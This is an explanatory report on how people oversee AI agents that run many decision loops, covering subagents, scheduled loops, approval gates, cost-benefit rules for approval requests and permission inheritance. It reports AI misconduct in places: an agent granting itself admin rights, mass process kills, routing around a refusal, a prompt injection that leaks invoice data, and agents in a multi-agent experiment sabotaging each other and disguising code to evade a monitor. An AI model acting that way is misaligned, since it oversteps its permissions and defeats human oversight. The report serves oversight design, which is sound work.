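# Human oversight of AI agents that run many decision loops at once

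## What it means for an agent to run several decision loops

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An agent's overseer is the person responsible for this oversight, who has to notice and correct what the agent does wrong.

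A person overseeing a chatbot checks one answer at a time. An agent produces a long series of actions, and many current agents run several series in parallel, choosing the next step in each independently. How one person should divide attention among these series depends on what counts as a single series, which is harder to define than it seems.

### The basic loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a short cycle at the core of every AI agent, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as the example. The harness, which is the program around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is a single action through software, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the earlier text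 and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. The agent can make hundreds of calls before control returns to the user.

Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code, its coding agent, to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the source and test files, edits the source, runs the tests again, sees all three pass, and reports the result. No person intervenes between these steps. Nobody wrote the edit in advance, and it depended on what the model had just read. A two-pass cap on the loop would have stopped the model before it made the edit.

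A *decision loop* is a repeated cycle in which a part of the system observes, chooses an action and acts without waiting for a person. Choosing here means that an agent works out its course of action at runtime, from its goal and from what it has just seen. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, separates generating a policy from executing one. His example of execution is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of servers in a desired state by applying a known sequence of corrections when the servers drift from it. The operator observes and acts with no person involved, but Foster does not count it as an agent because its developer fixed the mapping from observation to action before deployment.

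Foster treats the difference between fixed and generated policies as a continuum, from fixed procedures through planners to open-ended generation, so some cases will be borderline. The distinction is still useful because someone can inspect and test a fixed policy before it runs and then mostly leave it alone. A generated policy does not exist until the agent is working, so much of the oversight has to happen during or after that work.

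### Parallel calls and subagents

An agent can do many things at once after making a single decision. In Anthropic's development kit for Claude Code, the model can request several tool calls in one pass. The kit can run read-only calls, such as opening a file, at the same time, but it runs calls that change something one after another to avoid conflicts. If the model requests ten file reads in one pass, it has made one decision, and an overseer who understands the request understands all ten reads.

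Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates an agent's "brain" (the model and its harness) from its "hands" (the tools and the isolated environments where code runs). Each hand takes a name and an input and returns a string. The number of decision loops is therefore the number of brains, so an agent with one brain runs one loop, however many hands it has.

When an agent starts another agent, it adds another decision loop. This is easy to mistake for an ordinary tool call, because in both cases the first agent sends an instruction and gets text back.

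A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts, with its own instructions and its own decision loop. The *orchestrator* is the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code starts with a fresh context, which includes a task message and some project files but none of the earlier conversation. By default it works in the background while the main conversation continues, and it returns only its final report. Under the default settings, up to 20 subagents can run at once, and subagents can start subagents of their own, down to three layers below the main conversation.

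Several agents now make decisions, each with different information. The orchestrator chose how to split the task, and each subagent chooses how to do its part. Subagents start in the same working directory as the main conversation unless the user arranges an isolated copy of the code. Mitchell and colleagues point to failures between agents in such systems, when one doesn't pass on something another needs, or the other doesn't ask for it. An overseer who reads each report separately can easily miss these failures. Permission requests from background subagents all appear in the main session, labelled with the subagent's name, so the user answers questions from several lines of work whose earlier steps they may not have seen.

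### Loops that start while nobody is watching

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) sorts loops by what starts and stops them, and the types also differ in what the user hands over. In a turn-based loop, the user writes each prompt and can hand over the checking. In a goal-based loop, the user also hands over the stop condition by setting a target, and a second model sends the agent back to work until it meets the target or runs out of tries. In a time-based loop, a clock triggers the agent. In a proactive loop, an event or a schedule triggers the agent with no human present in real time, and the user no longer writes the individual prompts.

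A *background process* here is a loop that a timer or an event starts and that runs while nobody is watching. Agents that work this way over long periods are called always-on agents. The name is slightly misleading because they spend most of their time asleep, as Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains. When an event arrives, a session starts and the ordinary loop runs, then the agent saves what happened and goes back to sleep. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* uses the phrase "durable identities, not always-on processes". *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines these agents by their persistence, meaning that what an agent does now depends on state it accumulated earlier.

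Anthropic names five parts around the loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is a stored list where every event source writes events and a worker picks them up. Without one, two events that arrive together can start competing runs. The number of loops that start depends on how a developer connects events to runs, not on the inbox itself. For example, in Claude Code's scheduled tasks, which Anthropic runs in the cloud, two updates to the same proposed code change start two independent sessions.

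A timer fixes when an agent will make a decision before anyone knows the circumstances, and memory similarly fixes part of what the agent decides. Ding and colleagues give three examples: a stored preference that silently sets the details of a tool call, a saved credential that still grants access after the user meant it to lapse, and an old summary that overrides fresh evidence. In each case, part of the current decision was made weeks earlier, in a run that may have looked harmless.

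It can be unclear which permissions an absent user has given. When a scheduled task starts, Anthropic treats the saved prompt as the assignment, but not as consent to particular actions during the run. The work reaches the user through the outbox, where a short status can omit important details. A scheduled task shows as succeeded if its session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests and work the agent could not complete appear only in the transcript.

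Foster describes an agent that monitors a cloud deployment, detects an anomaly, and responds by provisioning resources and starting diagnostic tools. The cost becomes visible only after the spending has exceeded the budget.

### Testing the definition

A model that reads the error from a failed download and chooses whether to retry, change a setting or skip the file is running a decision loop. A script that retries the download three times, with a longer pause each time, also observes, acts and repeats, but it is not a decision loop because its author chose every response in advance. Anthropic recommends scripts for deterministic work because they cost less than having a model reason through the steps. Using a script also means the overseer has one fewer decision loop to oversee.

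A subagent that only searches is a harder case. Claude Code's Explore subagent, for example, can read files but has no permission to write or edit them. It is still a decision loop, because each search depends on what the last one found. It influences the orchestrator through its report. If Explore overlooks the one file that mattered, the orchestrator may make a bad edit for what look like good reasons. The report can also include text from files or web pages that no person has reviewed, so Claude Code scans subagents' reports for passages that imitate its own instructions. This kind of loop should be counted, though a person hardly needs to approve each search.

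A scheduled job that may deploy code contains a decision loop only if something in it chooses at runtime whether to deploy. A job that deploys whenever all tests pass follows a fixed rule and has no decision loop, but a job in which a model reads the logs and judges whether the build is ready does have one. In Anthropic's own example, which falls in between, a task runs checks after each deployment, scans the error logs and posts a "go" or "no-go" to the team's release channel. If a person reads the message and acts on it, the agent has given advice. If other software acts on it automatically, the agent has made the decision by posting it. A fixed script can still be dangerous without a decision loop, and it then needs care, mostly before the first run.

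### The maintenance agent

A hypothetical maintenance agent looks after a company's software and has one overseer. Its seven decision loops are an orchestrator, four coding subagents, a test watcher that starts when a test run finishes, and an updater that runs on a schedule. The test watcher counts as a decision loop because it reads each failure and chooses what to do about it, whereas a retry script that only reran the tests would not count.

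Together the loops make 600 tool calls an hour. Of these, 567, such as file edits, stay inside the workspace and can be undone. Another 30, such as tickets filed in another team's queue, reach outside the workspace but can also be undone. The remaining 3, such as emails to customers, cannot be undone. These numbers are illustrative.

### Four forms of oversight

A person can oversee an agent by approving an action beforehand, watching the agent work or reviewing the action afterwards, and may also have the power to stop the agent. Practitioners do not always divide oversight this way. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they used control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review after the fact. Much of this work happens before the agent starts the task,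 when developers configure it and settle a plan with it. This preparation shapes what a loop will attempt, but the timing of oversight here refers to when a person intervenes in a particular action.

An *approval gate* is a point at which an action waits until a person accepts or refuses it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Of the four forms, only approval can reliably prevent a single irreversible action, and only if the gate comes before the action. When an agent asks after it has committed the action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". A gate has no effect on actions that never reach it, and it cannot make the reviewer think. Requests that come too often or under time pressure can make the review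 worse.

For agents that run several decision loops, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding back only the actions that depend on the one under review, while independent branches continue. This keeps the system useful, but the situation can change while the person is reading. The paper therefore also proposes checking the dependent actions again, against current data, once the person has answered.

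Watching lets the overseer stop a bad sequence early, after the second wrong edit rather than the fortieth. It cannot prevent a quick single action, which is over before anyone can react. It also covers only the loop the overseer is looking at, which by definition excludes background processes. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about speed and adds that interactions between agents and subagents create further difficulty.

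Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can catch a reversible mistake while it is still easy to undo and can prevent similar mistakes later, but it cannot prevent the original one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls the longer-term version systemic oversight, such as when a designer tracks a model's drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it. How much a review catches depends on what the reviewer looks at. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

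Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo past ones. Someone has to notice a reason to stop it, unless a preset limit on passes or spending stops the agent automatically. With many loops, it also matters which parts stop. In Claude Code, refusing a subagent's tool call leaves the subagent running, and a background subagent can leave a command running after its own turn has ended. A spending cap takes effect only after the model response that reaches it, and the remaining subagents can spend more before they halt. *Regulating AI Agents* warns more generally that kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents.

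*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. This rules out the cautious policy of requiring approval for everything, even if only approval can reliably prevent an irreversible action. The maintenance agent shows the problem, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose the overseer needs 10 seconds per call, which is barely enough to read a command and the reason for it. Approving the agent's 600 calls an hour would then take 100 minutes, and a person working without pause could approve only 360. Since each loop waits for approval, the whole agent would slow to that pace and lose 40 percent of its output. The overseer would also spend only 10 seconds on each of the 3 calls in 600 that nobody can undo.

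## Which actions need a person's approval

An overseer who cannot approve everything should base approval requirements on the effects each loop can have, because a loop's name doesn't limit what it can do. A coding subagent that holds the company's email credentials can write to customers, while a scheduled updater that can only edit files in its workspace can do little lasting harm. Requiring approval for this updater because it runs at night, and exempting the subagent because it supposedly only writes code, would leave the riskier loop unchecked.

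Tool names are not a reliable guide to effects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the labels exactly matched those of human annotators 69 percent of the time. In a simulation where a user had forbidden one kind of action, the program let through 14 percent of the tools that could perform it. The model saw only each tool's general description, but the harm depends on the particular call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of uploading code, which can be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public.

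Sometimes even the individual call looks harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the pending call can't tell that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows.

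### What makes an effect serious

Reversibility is the first criterion in most schemes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks it as the most important criterion for deciding whether to automate an action, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse because of what it triggers, such as a contract or a sale.

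Irreversible actions also seem to be rare, so requiring approval for them takes little of a person's time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 0.8 percent of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface as irreversible. The maintenance agent's overseer could spend two minutes on each of its 3 irreversible calls in 6 minutes an hour, while a hasty look at every call would take 100 minutes (illustrative numbers).

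*Reach outside the workspace* matters because it changes who a mistake affects and who can fix it. The overseer can revert a bad edit inside the workspace alone. If the agent files a mistaken ticket in another team's queue, withdrawing it is easy, but someone may already have spent a morning on it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. By default, it treats the working directory and the code repositories connected to it at the start of the session as trusted, and everything else as external.

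The credentials an action uses or hands out limit how much damage it can do. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Nothing would have broken immediately, but anyone holding the role could later have done almost anything. A reviewer should consider the worst of those later uses.

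The next factor is *whether the user asked for the action*. An action can stay within an agent's permissions and still go beyond its task, which Yan calls overreach. Her study gives the example of an assistant that reads recent bank transactions because they might help with a travel budget. In auto mode, a user's consent covers only what the user specifically states. According to Anthropic, telling Claude that it may force-push, which overwrites a codebase's shared history, doesn't unblock the action. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers only that one action.

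Finally, *harm may occur before a person can react*. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. Only a check beforehand helps against commands like these. But some actions, such as cutting off an intruder, cannot wait for a person's review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time for review, the action must either run without approval or not be automated.

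### When a request is worth its cost

Many actions meet one or two of these criteria and not the others, so some way of weighing them is needed. A simple expected-value rule is to ask when

p × L × q > c,

where p is the chance that the action causes harm, L is the loss if it does, q is the chance that the overseer catches the problem when asked, and c is the cost of the request in attention and delay. Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. A request removes only the share that the overseer catches, and it costs c whether or not anything was wrong.

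Suppose a deployment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and an approval request costs $10. The expected loss is $50. If the overseer catches four problems in five (q = 0.8), the request is worth $40, more than it costs. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught a dangerous command at a much lower rate, q = 0.136. At that rate, the request is worth only $6.80, which is below its $10 cost. The request breaks even at q = 0.2.

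A result below c does not make the action safe, because most of the $50 expected loss remains. Having an inattentive overseer review the action is an expensive way to reduce that loss. It may be better to take away the credential, run the action in an isolated copy first, or forbid it.

The criteria fit the rule fairly well. Reversibility, reach and credentials mostly determine L, and an action nobody asked for has a higher p. The time available determines whether a later review could catch the problem more cheaply. Under this rule, irreversibility alone is a poor reason to request approval. An automatic email confirming that a ticket has arrived can't be recalled, but if the worst outcome is a $100 annoyance, requesting approval is worth 8 cents at the same p and q.

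Both q and c depend on what the request shows. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds. With the fullest format, which quoted the user's original restriction, gave the exact action and linked it to the earlier steps that mattered, they approved 24.2 percent and took 33.2 seconds. So q rose from 0.45 to about 0.76 while the time doubled. With the $50 expected loss, this raises the value of asking from $22.50 to about $38, so the fuller request is the better choice even if c doubles to $20. Most of the gain came from showing more information. Arranging the same facts better also seemed to help, but the study was too small to be sure.

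The volunteers also refused more of the harmless requests when the formats were fuller, 14.2 percent compared with 8.3 percent. The rule leaves out the harm from these refusals unless c includes it, and that harm could be large. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who refuses harmless requests at the higher rate blocks about 142 of them for every harmful request received. Real reviewers probably refuse far less often when harmful requests are this rare, but they probably also catch a smaller share of them.

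Asking a person is also only one of several possible checks. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a choice between running an action directly, verifying it, trying it in a sandbox or asking a person. For each action, the system estimates the expected harm that would remain under each option, adds the resources that option would use, and picks the lowest total. In simulated runs of 20 actions, with the same amount of computing for each method, 14.75 percent of runs had a harmful side effect when the system checked the actions most likely to fail, whatever their consequences. The full rule reduced this to 7.02 percent. Ranking actions by probability of failure times consequence reduced it to 5.82 percent, but sent 12.6 percent of actions to a person, compared with 8.7 percent under the full rule. When the system could only verify actions, and could no longer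 send reversible ones to a sandbox and irreversible ones to a person, 15.53 percent of runs had a harmful side effect.

These results are useful for comparing ways to allocate scrutiny. They do not measure how much harm approval prevents, because the simulation assumes that a human reviewer removes 96 percent of failures.

### How uncertain p and L are

The example looks too precise. If p is one in ten thousand rather than one in a thousand, the $40 request becomes a $4 request and the decision flips. An overseer could hardly tell these two rates apart from experience, because the actions for which p matters most supply the least evidence about it. At 3 irreversible calls an hour, the maintenance agent would take about 333 hours to make a thousand of them, and at p = 0.001 those calls would cause one failure on average.

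More data improves the risk estimate only slowly. Zhang and colleagues used 40,000 simulated records to try to certify a safe threshold for running actions without a check, but the statistical margin was still about 0.010, roughly twice the true risk of the actions that ran unchecked. A real agent's work also changes from month to month in ways a simulator's doesn't. The loss L is no easier to estimate, since a bad deployment might take an engineer an afternoon to fix or lose the company its largest customer.

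An action with a low expected loss can still carry a small chance of a very large one. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $500,000 has an expected loss of $5, so the rule would never request approval at c = $10. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses a decision rule that lets an action go ahead only if its expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a loss above some threshold is below a set limit. With a threshold of $100,000 and a limit of one in a million, this rule would stop the action above. Its weakness is that the second condition depends on the probability of a rare disaster, which is the hardest number to estimate.

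Organisations tend to decide which actions need approval by category. Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60 percent of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as repairs to connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not act on the remaining 10 percent, which include production deployments and security changes.

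This approach needs no estimate of p and is probably right for most teams. But the categories can contain mistakes. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can revoke access in seconds, but that doesn't recover anything someone copied in the meantime.

The rule is still useful for checking such categories. Someone who is unsure about a number can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. If L is large and nobody can undo the action, it makes sense to keep requiring approval until there is good evidence that p is low. For the maintenance agent's 567 reversible calls inside the workspace, no plausible estimate would justify 567 approval requests an hour.

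### Approving an action, a plan, a permission or a result

A person can give approval at several levels, such as a whole plan or a single action, and the level may matter as much as which actions need approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take a particular action.

The thirteenfold difference between the two figures doesn't show how much more carefully people check plans. Most permission requests are for routine commands that should be approved, while refusing a plan often just means wanting something different. In Claude Code, the button for refusing a plan reads "No, keep planning". Still, people do seem able to form an opinion about a plan, because it describes a purpose in words they can compare with what they wanted, and they see it before any work has gone into carrying it out. IMDA suggests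 letting people edit a plan, which uses more of what they know than a yes or no.

Approving a plan still leaves the agent to choose each step at runtime. Someone who approves "clean up the old test data" has not seen the command that deletes it. After approving a plan in Claude Code, the user can either review each edit or leave the rest to auto mode. A person checks the actual edits only under the first option.

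Standing permissions go further by approving a whole class of actions in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had a rule that allows an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can itself run any shell command. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

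A rule like "allow Python" lets an agent run any Python code, whatever its effects. Auto mode sets aside such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Even a narrow rule can permit more than it seems to, because the tests may include code the agent just wrote.

Yan tested rules about consequences with 113 people who had no software background. They all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some reviewed every action themselves, some had a model approve the ones that looked safe, and some first wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of consequence. The rule-writers blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, compared with 59.6 percent for the people who reviewed every action.

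Overreaching actions got through in the rule-writing group mostly because the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they tended to say yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group. The "never" rules stopped another 31 outright. Yan doesn't establish why rule-writers approved more when asked, and she recruited some of them separately after the random assignment, so the size of the gap between groups is less certain than its direction. Still, a standing rule seems to save attention only when its author is willing to decide in advance.

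The remaining option is to approve the finished result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared this with intermediate checks in *When Should Users Check?*. Of the 48 participants, 81 percent preferred the intermediate checks. These checks also cut completion time by 13.54 percent, because an early error can otherwise spoil the later steps that depend on it. Participants could fix the agent's mistakes and redo the steps, though. Approving the finished result works for a proposed code change, which stays in the workspace until someone accepts it, but not for an email that has already been sent.

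This suggests that the maintenance agent's overseer could agree on a plan with the orchestrator, review the finished code changes as a whole instead of the 567 calls behind them, and require individual approval only for the few actions that could do serious, permanent harm.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide which agent actions need a person's approval. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who use coding agents, then based a survey on the recurring answers. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

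The reasons respondents scrutinize requests look much like the criteria above. About 77 percent said they check requests more carefully when the action would write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent when the request is unexpected. Two thirds are less likely to approve an action that doesn't fit the task. But 82 percent are more willing to approve when the agent works in an isolated environment, and 81 percent when the access has clear bounds. Sixty-two percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never grant administrator rights.

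Participants' accounts of their own attention are harder to interpret. Seventy percent said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48 percent said they read the requests carefully. A third skim, a fifth approve by default, and a third have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Salerno and colleagues acknowledge that these are self-reports, and people rarely overstate their own carelessness. The 3 percent rejection rate in Claude Code comes from a different population, but it isn't evidence that most users weigh each request.

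One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected what they had meant. A refusal can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should let people say which.

### Hard cases

A reversible action can need approval when an agent repeats it many times. Suppose the maintenance agent wants to file tickets in another team's queue, and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and would cost $5 to clear up (all numbers here are illustrative). At q = 0.8, a request about one ticket is worth 4 cents, so the agent shouldn't ask. But if it files a thousand tickets from one template, a mistake in the template makes them all wrong, at a cost of $5,000. If the chance of that is also 1 percent, a single request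 about the batch is worth $40. The overseer should therefore approve the decision that produces the actions, either before the first action or when the count passes some limit. Anthropic's default rules follow the same logic, since they block mass deletion in cloud storage but let Claude delete particular jobs that it started itself.

Repetition can also make later errors more harmful than early ones, if the agent builds on work that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect and looks for the policy that minimizes the combined cost of harm and review. When the expected harm per action is constant and below the cost of review, that policy is to review nothing. When harm grows with the share of unreviewed actions, it can be better to review some of them. In an example where harm starts at a third of the review cost, the best share to review is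 about a fifth. This fraction depends on an assumed rate of spread, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the number.

A read-only call can still expose a secret. Of the practitioners, 98 percent were more comfortable with read-only access, yet most would never grant access to sensitive data, and a single read-only call can expose sensitive data. Although reading a password changes nothing, any later call can pass it on once it is in the agent's context. Schemes that rank actions by how they change the world will miss this risk. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, read-only actions are assumed to have low consequences and can never go to a person for approval.

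Asking the overseer often doesn't help either. If the test watcher wants to open a build log that contains a database password, the request shows only the file's name, so q is close to zero. It would be better to keep the password out of the log, or to keep the log away from the loop. If neither is possible, the check should come at the point where the information could leave. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, Claude can read a file of credentials and send each one to the service it belongs to, but is blocked from printing a live credential into the transcript. Hossain and colleagues use software to track which sources went into each file, so that a later request to send the file can list them.

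A backup may make a deletion reversible. Suppose a company can restore a $50,000 database for $500. At p = 0.001 and q = 0.8, a request is worth 40 cents if the backup is certain to work. The backup would have to fail about one time in four for the request to be worth $10. An untested backup might well fail that often, and even a recent one lacks any work done since it ran. Anthropic handles a small version of this problem in Claude Code. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the program checks whether there is any and shows the result to the reviewing model.

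The calculation also assumes that the deletion and the failure of the backup are independent. If the agent's credentials reach both copies, one mistaken command can remove both, and L is back to $50,000. A person looking at a delete request will rarely know whether these assumptions hold. A scheduled test restore and a backup account that the agent cannot write to would be better reasons to skip the request than a description that mentions a backup.

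## How permission passes to subagents and how their actions combine

An overseer who gives one agent a permission may end up giving it to several, because that agent can delegate part of the work to subagents. Suppose the maintenance agent's overseer lets the orchestrator publish packages to the company's internal registry for an afternoon, and the orchestrator then starts its four coding subagents. The subagents could inherit the permission, receive a narrower version that covers a single package, or have to ask the overseer again.

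Full inheritance lets the work continue without interruption, but it gives every loop a permission that perhaps only one of them needs. A narrower set of permissions limits the damage if someone can tell in advance what each subagent will need. Asking again lets the overseer judge a concrete action, but it can require as many as four more requests, which a busy person may read less carefully than the original one.

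### What current products pass on

Claude Code subagents mostly inherit their permissions from the main session. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent gets nearly all the tools of the main conversation and runs in the same permission mode unless its definition sets another. Claude Code ignores that setting if the main session accepts edits automatically, uses auto mode or bypasses prompts. A subagent defined to ask before acting will therefore hardly ever ask in a session that bypasses prompts. A subagent can bypass prompts only when the main session does, even if its own definition sets that mode.

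The user can still narrow a subagent's list of tools, but an entry meant to stop it from running `git push` takes away its whole shell. To block only that command, the user has to write a rule for the entire session. A short list can also allow more than it seems to. Anthropic describes an example research subagent, which has only reading, searching and shell tools, as unable to edit or write files. But a shell command can write a file, so whether the subagent can do so depends on the checks that apply to shell commands.

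Permission can also spread from a subagent to the rest of the session. When a background subagent asks for approval and the user picks an answer that lasts beyond that one call, Claude Code applies the answer throughout the session, including in the main conversation. An overseer who thinks she is answering only one coding subagent may have given the same permission to the orchestrator and the other three subagents.

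Agents can't approve actions for each other. In Claude Code, a message from an agent doesn't count as the user's answer to a pending request and can't change a subagent's permission settings. Without this rule, an orchestrator could get the work finished by telling its subagents that the user had agreed.

According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, subagents in Codex inherit the current sandbox policy, which sets a technical boundary around the files and network an agent can reach. OpenAI adds that the programs Codex launches, such as a test runner, inherit it too. A user can define a particular subagent as read-only, but Codex reapplies any choices the user made during the session, even when the subagent's file has different defaults. A read-only reviewer may therefore not stay read-only after the user turns off approvals.

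A Codex subagent's approval request can appear while the user is looking at another thread. The request shows its source thread, which the user can open before answering. If the request can't be shown to anyone, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error. This is safer than allowing the action, though the parent may then look for another way to do the same thing.

OpenAI's page states that Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. But *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode in which Codex may start them whenever delegation looks useful. In this mode, a user can approve a task without knowing how many loops will work on it, although the parent's sandbox and the limits on the number of subagents still apply.

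### Checks when work changes hands

A subagent can inherit permission settings exactly and still lose track of what the user wanted. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called the classifier reviews actions by comparing them with the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message. If a user asks an agent to tidy the test data and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete the test database, the deletion would appear, inside the subagent, to be exactly what the user requested.

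Claude Code therefore checks the task description before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that an agent wrote it, and can refuse the delegation. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the subagent's actions go through the same rules as the parent's while it works, and the classifier reviews its full action history when it finishes, because even a subagent with a harmless task may have read hostile instructions on a web page. The classifier also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

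The check when a subagent returns is weaker than the check when it starts. If the return check finds a problem, it puts a warning at the top of the subagent's report, but the orchestrator still receives the results. If a separate safety system refuses the review request, the report arrives marked as unreviewed. By then the subagent has already acted, so the check mainly protects the orchestrator's next decision.

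Each of these checks also focuses on one subagent. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups, and that monitoring agents separately can miss a harmful job split into harmless-looking parts. The check at delegation probably has the best chance of detecting such a split, since the parent's record should include the earlier delegations, but it happens before the new subagent has done anything.

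### Harm that arises between loops

Suppose one of the maintenance agent's coding subagents copies real customer records into a test file to reproduce a bug. Another subagent packages the test folder and attaches it to a ticket that an outside contractor can read. The request to send the files looks harmless, as with the supplier invoices that Hossain and colleagues describe. But here the two actions that together disclose the data belong to different loops, and neither subagent needed to know what the other was doing.

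Giving one loop access to the data and another access to the network doesn't prevent this if both use the same directory. The restriction has to cover the route out of the shared workspace. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one such restriction. By default, Codex runs with the network off and can usually write only to the current workspace. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that, for its own use of Codex, the company allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. That would stop an upload to an unknown site, but a company's ticket system would probably be an expected destination, so someone would still need to check where the attachment's contents came from.

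Loops can also undo each other's work. Suppose the maintenance agent's scheduled updater installs a new version of a library overnight because the old one has a security flaw. In the morning, the test watcher detects that the new version breaks a test, so it restores the old one. Both loops have done their jobs, and an overseer who looked at either change alone would be right to allow it. This could repeat every day for a month, with the log showing two successful tasks a day while the flaw remains unfixed.

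It would help if only one of these loops could change library versions and the other had to escalate. Giving subagents separate copies of the code, as Claude Code can, stops them from overwriting each other's files, but their version changes still conflict when someone merges the copies. An overseer who checks the seven loops one at a time makes seven checks, but any of the 21 pairs of loops could interfere with each other.

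### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests what happens when loops have conflicting goals. Three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to migrate a Python program on a fourth machine to another language. A person could reasonably have approved any one of the three tasks, but they conflicted because each instance had a different target language. The instances started with no information that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed the agents over four hours.

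With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

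The models differed more in how the conflicts ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene.

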